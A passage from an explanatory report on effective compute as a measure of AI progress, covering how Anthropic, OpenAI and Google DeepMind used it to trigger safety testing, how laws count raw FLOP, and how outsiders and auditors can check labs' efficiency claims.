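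The first two would mean that Anthropic's trigger could have missed a large gain in a relevant ability even if the company had measured effective compute correctly. The third would support the critics' view that fourfold was too wide for this kind of task. In each case, Anthropic chose to run the safety tests, and a less cautious company following the same rule could have skipped them.

### Version 2.2 and the open research question

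When version 2.0 of its policy took effect in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported in its public change log that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It also admitted that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on rough predictions. The company thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

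The new policy kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the sixfold buffer and extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently when they could have been making the tests more thorough.

By version 2.2, in May 2025, the definition was more precise. A K-fold increase in effective compute meant that a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks improved as much as it would from scaling up the baseline model's training compute K times. This wording fits the equal-loss reading, since it starts from the model's performance rather than the compute used. Anthropic planned to track the measure during pretraining on a weighted combination of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure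 with a similar one.

Using relevant datasets would help with a case like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because a large improvement in coding would count for more. But whether a test took place could then depend on how the datasets were weighted. Suppose a new model's loss on code matches a sixfold scale-up of the baseline, while its loss on scientific text matches only a twofold one. If the company averages the logarithms of these multipliers with equal weights, the result is 3.5 and there is no test. If code gets two-thirds of the weight, the result is 4.2 and the full tests begin.

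The separate six-month trigger covered post-training, for which the company had no metric. Elsewhere in the policy, it informally estimated that post-training adds the equivalent of a threefold increase in compute each year, or about 1.7-fold in six months. A model just short of both triggers could therefore be almost seven times ahead of the last fully tested model (4 × 1.7). With the original three-month limit, the figure would have been about 5.3, within the old sixfold buffer. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could still order a test at any time.

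Version 2.2 also used effective compute to limit further training. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, the company would not train another model of "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute. It would monitor models during pretraining and pause training on any that reached this level.

Anthropic's other use of effective compute was to set a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024, frontier training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold and post-training 3-fold, for combined growth of about 35-fold a year. Two years of progress at that rate is 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. The threshold would be met if the effective compute of the world's most capable model rose 1,000-fold in one year, or if Anthropic projected that it would. The figure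 of 1,000 is very uncertain. The 2.8 estimate came from Epoch AI's study of algorithmic progress in language models, and using either end of that study's confidence interval, 1.8 or 6.3, would move the threshold to about 500 or 6,300.

### What replaced the trigger

Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they could cause harm and what safeguards are in place. It must also publish an analysis of how a newly released model affects the risks if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, a threshold the policy does not quantify.

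Under version 3.4, in effect from July 2026, Anthropic compares a new public model with every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The term "effective compute" appears only in changelog entries about earlier versions.

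A footnote about automated AI research uses a related phrase, "effective scaleup". In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so the yearly scale-up is ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would make it something like 81-fold. These figures are not a new threshold. Anthropic now asks whether AI capabilities overall are improving twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and whether automation is a plausible cause. It acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

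Anthropic attributes the rewrite of the policy to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This explains why Anthropic stopped making some commitments that would hold regardless of what its competitors do, but it has little to do with how to measure a model's progress.

The new rule is better suited to gains from post-training, because Anthropic can consider any evidence of greater ability. It also gives the company more discretion. Under the old rule, an outsider with the baseline and the loss measurements could in principle have checked whether a model had crossed the threshold. Checking whether a model is "significantly more capable" first requires agreement on what that means.

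### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI chose a shorter interval. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Over a 64-fold increase in effective compute, testing at every doubling gives six tests, compared with three at every quadrupling. The framework did not define effective compute. Listing breakthroughs separately was a useful precaution, because a new method might improve an ability without raising effective compute as OpenAI measured it. The framework also used compute efficiency to judge an AI's own research ability. One example of its highest risk level was a model that could find and validate a twofold efficiency gain by itself.

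OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier even if only OpenAI uses it, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. OpenAI runs automated tests on all of these before deployment, and some also get a slower investigation by experts. A company that tests every major release this way has less need to test at set intervals of effective compute. It can still miss dangerous abilities that appear during training, so OpenAI also tests a model partway through development if forecasts suggest a severe risk.

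OpenAI said in the same document that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before, which let it release better models more often. It did not give this as its reason for dropping the doubling rule, but it is a good reason, because a model like o1 could improve greatly with a little extra training without coming close to doubling its compute.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had the widest testing interval of the three. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the second version, from February 2025, it planned instead to regularly test its most powerful models and any that might show an exceptional increase in ability.

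### Laws that count raw FLOP

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, policies like these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But the EU and California count raw FLOP rather than effective compute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

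These legal thresholds determine which developers or models have extra duties, while the fourfold rule determined when Anthropic had to test again. OpenAI uses legal compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for models covered by the EU law, but not in its Preparedness Framework.

Raw FLOP is easier to audit than effective compute, because an inspector can compare a count from the model's design with one from the chip records. A developer can also estimate it before training begins. An inspector checking effective compute would also need the baseline models, the fitted curve and the test text. A company that wanted to stay under a legal limit could choose test text on which its new recipe has little advantage. This could lower its effective compute figure substantially, since Magic's multiplier over DeepSeek V4 Pro's recipe was almost six times higher on computer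 science papers than on mathematics papers.

The main weakness of a raw threshold is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 10^25 FLOP and keeps it for three years. If efficiency improves 1.57-fold a year, a developer could by the end match the ability of a 10^25 FLOP run from the start of the period with about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At threefold a year, the developer would need 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and at tenfold, only 10^22. The EU can respond by changing the threshold or by designating a less compute-intensive model as a systemic risk. A company whose model exceeds the limit can also argue that the model is an exception.

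Effective compute tracks capability more closely than the EU's compute count when a model improves through a better architecture or optimizer. It can also account for distillation, because a small model's loss reflects what it learned from a larger one, even though the EU's count may leave out the larger model's training. Neither measure handles reinforcement learning well.

For a law, raw FLOP seems the better starting point, since a threshold is hard to enforce if the regulator can't check it. But even a raw FLOP count can be uncertain near the threshold. Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, but its reinforcement learning used 2.2 times as many chip-days. If each chip-day had produced as much useful arithmetic as in pretraining, the total would be about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently,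 so the real total is probably lower. Reflection AI could calculate it from its logs of the tokens that the model generated and trained on, and an inspector with the same logs could check the calculation.

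## Judging a lab's claim from what it has disclosed

AI companies often publish claims about compute and capability without the measurements behind them. An outsider may have to judge a claim from only a chart or a sentence in a blog post.

### OpenAI's two forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI published forecasts of GPT-4's loss and coding ability. To forecast the loss, it trained models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, measured their loss on its own codebase, which it had kept out of training, and fitted a curve with a floor to the results. OpenAI calls the forecast highly accurate and shows the match on a chart, but gives no error figure. A 1 per cent error in loss would be hard to see on a chart, but on Chinchilla's curve it corresponds to about a twofold difference in compute.

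The coding forecast used HumanEval and models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It assumed that

$$-\operatorname{mean}_P\big[\ln(\text{pass rate})\big] = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

where P is a group of problems, C is training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. A problem's pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. Krajewski and colleagues later used the same form for accuracy.

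The logarithm limits what the formula can forecast. A pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm, so every model used in the fit has to solve every problem in the group at least once. This is probably why OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The formula also doesn't give an ordinary HumanEval score, because it averages the logarithms of the pass rates. If a model's pass rates on two problems are 90 and 10 per cent, their ordinary average is 50 per cent, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 30 per cent. GPT-4 scored 67 per cent on the whole benchmark, and OpenAI published no forecast of that score.

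OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty and charted only the third easiest. It reports that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. A few flawed problems could cause this when pass rates are close to 100 per cent, but OpenAI doesn't explain the miss.

OpenAI privately recorded the coding forecasts before training finished, using only information available before training began. Outsiders have to trust its account, whereas Marin made its forecasts publicly.

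OpenAI gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so extending the earlier results would have led to a forecast of a poor score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Both forecasts concern a single recipe. They are evidence that OpenAI could predict the results of scaling it up, but they don't show how much more efficient it was than GPT-3's.

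### Private code as the test text

In a 2025 talk on GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff said the company's internal codebase was still its best held-out text for testing models, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the talk. They joked that a model is its "monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

They were concerned about contamination, because a change that only helps a model memorize test text that leaked into its training data would look like a gain in intelligence. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, also describes loss on private text as the core measure for GPT-4.5.

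Private code also has weaknesses as a test set. It covers one kind of text in one company's style, and it changes over time. If the company's models write some of the code, later models may predict it more easily because it resembles text they trained on. A lab that wants to compare models from different years therefore needs to keep a fixed copy.

In the same talk, OpenAI staff said that each whole number in the GPT series represented a hundredfold increase, and that GPT-4.5 was meant to be another tenfold jump. A tenfold jump in raw compute is very different from one in effective compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it would raise effective compute ninefold in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so a tenfold jump would require hardly any growth in raw compute.

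### Amodei's yearly rate

In January 2025, Amodei cited his team's 2020 estimate that efficiency was improving by 1.68 times a year, which is Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time expressed as a yearly rate. He guessed that the pace had since risen to about 4 times a year, but offered no measurements for the higher figure.

He used this rate to argue that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was not a breakthrough. After a year of progress, a model of equal quality would cost about a quarter as much to train. He also judged V3 to be behind the best US models by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve. Together, these figures imply that V3 would be on trend if it cost about one-eighth as much to train as US models developed a year earlier.

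DeepSeek reported that V3 cost about $6 million to train, and Amodei put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was five times cheaper, less than the eightfold saving Amodei expected. But at the 2020 rate, the expected saving would be only 3.4 times, and V3 would be ahead of the trend.

Amodei's conclusion therefore depends on two judgements that outsiders can't check. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls on chips. These are good reasons to want the measurements, though they don't make his figures wrong.

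### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic has since begun tracking its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic introduced this version in the April 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

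Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the index over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, this ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three dates the company used. The later line is fitted to only a few models, and few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

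The slope ratio can be converted into growth in effective compute if the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, as the Rosetta Stone method assumes. With the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic's earlier safety policy took as normal, a ratio of 2 would come close to the policy's old 1,000-fold threshold. The reported range of ratios would then correspond to growth of about 740-fold to more than 4 million-fold a year. The upper figure is hard to believe, so the ratio is better evidence that progress sped up than of how much it sped up.

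Outsiders could apply the same method to public scores, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers without its internal benchmarks. They also can't check its explanation for the bend. Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It says the details are too sensitive to publish, though it gave external reviewers more information.

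Anthropic was still using the index in November 2026, when *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the company's latest system card and gave the index its own section. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes overall that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI.

### Meta's tenfold claim

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that the company's new pretraining recipe can reach the same capabilities as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta rebuilt its pretraining over nine months, changing the architecture, optimization and choice of data. To measure the gain in effective compute, it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance.

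| Item | What Meta states | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | "The same capabilities" | Whether this means loss or benchmark scores, and on what text or tests |
| Small models | "A series of small models" | How many, how large, and how many tokens each |
| Curve | A scaling law | The formula, its floor, and how far it extends beyond the data |
| Baseline | Llama 4 Maverick | Which version, and how Meta counted its compute |
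| Result | "Over an order of magnitude" | The exact figure and its uncertainty |

*Life After Llama*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture or training data.

Meta appears to have extended the new recipe's curve to Maverick's level of performance, whereas labs normally extend the baseline's curve. Because Maverick actually reached that level, the target can't lie below the baseline's floor. But the comparison depends on a single older model, so any peculiarity of that model affects the multiplier.

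Overtraining is one such peculiarity. By Meta's published figures, Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,300 tokens per active parameter. The 6ND rule puts its training compute at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the small Muse models were compute-optimal, part of the compute saving would come from ending overtraining, which requires no new technique. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, that change alone reduced compute by a factor of between 2 and 5.5, depending on the constants. The saving for a mixture-of-experts model could be quite different, but it could still account for a large part of a tenfold gain.

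Meta also trained Maverick partly by distilling a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. If Meta counted any of Behemoth's compute as Maverick's, the multiplier would be higher.

The curve's uncertainty also matters. A tenfold saving means the new recipe would match Maverick with about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the largest small model used 10^22 FLOP, the curve has to hold up to 22 times that compute. A 1 per cent error in the forecast loss could turn a true multiplier of 10 into an estimate of about 5 or 20.

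If Meta measured performance by benchmark scores, its new data could account for much of the gain, and the multiplier might not hold on other tests. The version of Maverick used for the scores would also matter. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta admitted using specialized, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its published results.

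A tenfold gain is plausible. About a year passed between the two releases, and outside estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from less than twofold to twentyfold. Meta was probably also catching up, since Kahn notes that Llama 4 was widely criticized. If Maverick's recipe was one-third as efficient as the best of its day, a tenfold improvement would put Meta only about 3.3 times ahead of where the leaders had been a year earlier. Meta also says Muse Spark is much more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison". Rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their best models, so this comparison almost certainly excludes them.

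### Eight questions for any claim

The same gaps recur in other companies' claims, and a reader can look for them with a few questions.

1. What is the baseline? A multiplier over a company's own disappointing model says little about its position among competitors.
2. Which text or tests did the lab use? Microsoft AI raised the number of experts in its architecture from 256 to 1,024 and found a multiplier of 1.41 on general-knowledge text but only 1.13 on multilingual text.
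3. How did the lab count compute, and did it apply one rule to both sides of the comparison?
4. At what scale did it measure the gain? If the multiplier comes only from small models, ask whether it rose, fell or stayed level as they grew.
5. Had the learning rate finished decaying in every run?
6. Did the lab tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new recipe?
7. How far does the curve extend beyond the largest run? A useful answer also gives the range of multipliers from other curves that fit nearly as well.
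8. When did the lab record its forecast, and who saw it? A forecast made public before the result is the strongest evidence, because the lab can't quietly replace or drop it.

A large multiplier can be credible even if the lab has left out a few details. If poor tuning of the baseline accounted for a factor of 2, a multiplier of 10 measured within the range of the baseline runs would still be 5, but a multiplier of 1.2 could disappear.

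### How much companies disclose

Microsoft AI answers more of these questions than OpenAI or Meta, although its test text is private too. It describes nearly 40 sets of text in five categories and publishes the weight of each category: 50 per cent for coding, 17.5 for science and engineering, 17.5 for mathematics, 10 for general knowledge and 5 for multilingual text. Because it also gives results by category, readers with other priorities can apply their own weights. For the change to 1,024 experts, Microsoft AI's weighted multiplier is 1.35, and a simple average of the five categories is 1.32.

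The company also discloses enough for outsiders to see a weakness in its multipliers, which come from models much less overtrained than the one it built. It ran most of its architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. The final model has 34.7 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main phase, or about 860 per active parameter.

| Lab and model | Final training compute | Text or tests | Small models | Form of the curve |
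|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Withheld | Its own code | Compute, as a fraction of GPT-4's | Given |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Not stated | Not stated | Sizes not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Not stated | Mostly internal benchmarks | Not part of the method | Two straight lines |
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Thinking-1 | Can be calculated | Private, with categories and weights | Eight sizes, 0.4 to 36 billion active parameters | Given |
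| Reflection AI, Beam | Can be calculated | Its own code and web sets | About 0.3 to 6 billion active parameters | Given |

### Reasons for secrecy

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and methods, citing competition and safety. Microsoft AI keeps its full list of datasets and suppliers private for legal and privacy reasons as well.

An efficient training recipe is commercially valuable, and published methods spread quickly. Amodei expected both US and Chinese labs to adopt any of DeepSeek's published techniques they had not already found.

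There is also a security argument for withholding efficient training recipes, because publishing them could undo part of the effect of export controls. For a developer that can't buy enough chips, learning a method that doubles compute efficiency is about as good as doubling its chip supply.

Private test text is a special case, because later models might train on it once it was public.

These reasons justify withholding an architecture or a dataset, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold a forecast's percentage error, the number of random seeds, or whether the learning rate had decayed. A competitor would gain little from knowing that a multiplier of 10 has a range of 6 to 15. A company can also publish a scaling curve without revealing how much compute it used, as OpenAI did by plotting each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's.

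### What auditors could check without publication

An auditor with access to a company's records could test a claim and publish only the conclusion. In 2023, OpenAI committed to independent auditing and planned to share more technical details with third parties. METR's work with Anthropic shows how much private access can add, although that work assesses a model's ability to do AI research, not a compute multiplier.

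In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with the model being roughly on trend, and a small amount of private evidence from Anthropic supported this. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible.

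For a compute multiplier, an auditor could make four checks.

- **Refit the curve.** With the compute and final loss of every small run, the auditor could try other floors, hold out the largest models, and report the range of multipliers. The company would not have to explain its architecture.
- **Supply new text.** The auditor could bring private text that the company has never seen and measure the loss of both models on it. This would show whether the company had chosen text that favoured its new recipe.
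- **Repeat a small run.** A model trained with 10^20 FLOP would take about 60 hours on one of Beam's chips at the speed and utilization that Reflection AI reports. The auditor could choose the random seed and compare the loss with the company's records.
- **Check the date of a forecast.** Before training ends, the company could publish a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file containing its forecast. The auditor could later recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had changed the file.

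A hash doesn't stop a company from recording several forecasts and revealing only the best one, so the auditor would need to know how many the company recorded. The refitting check has a similar weakness, because a company could leave out runs that went badly. Comparing the list of runs with the chip records would make such omissions harder.

Auditors also need enough independence to publish unwelcome findings. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. This arrangement lets a company protect its secrets, but readers can't see what changed between the draft and the published summary.
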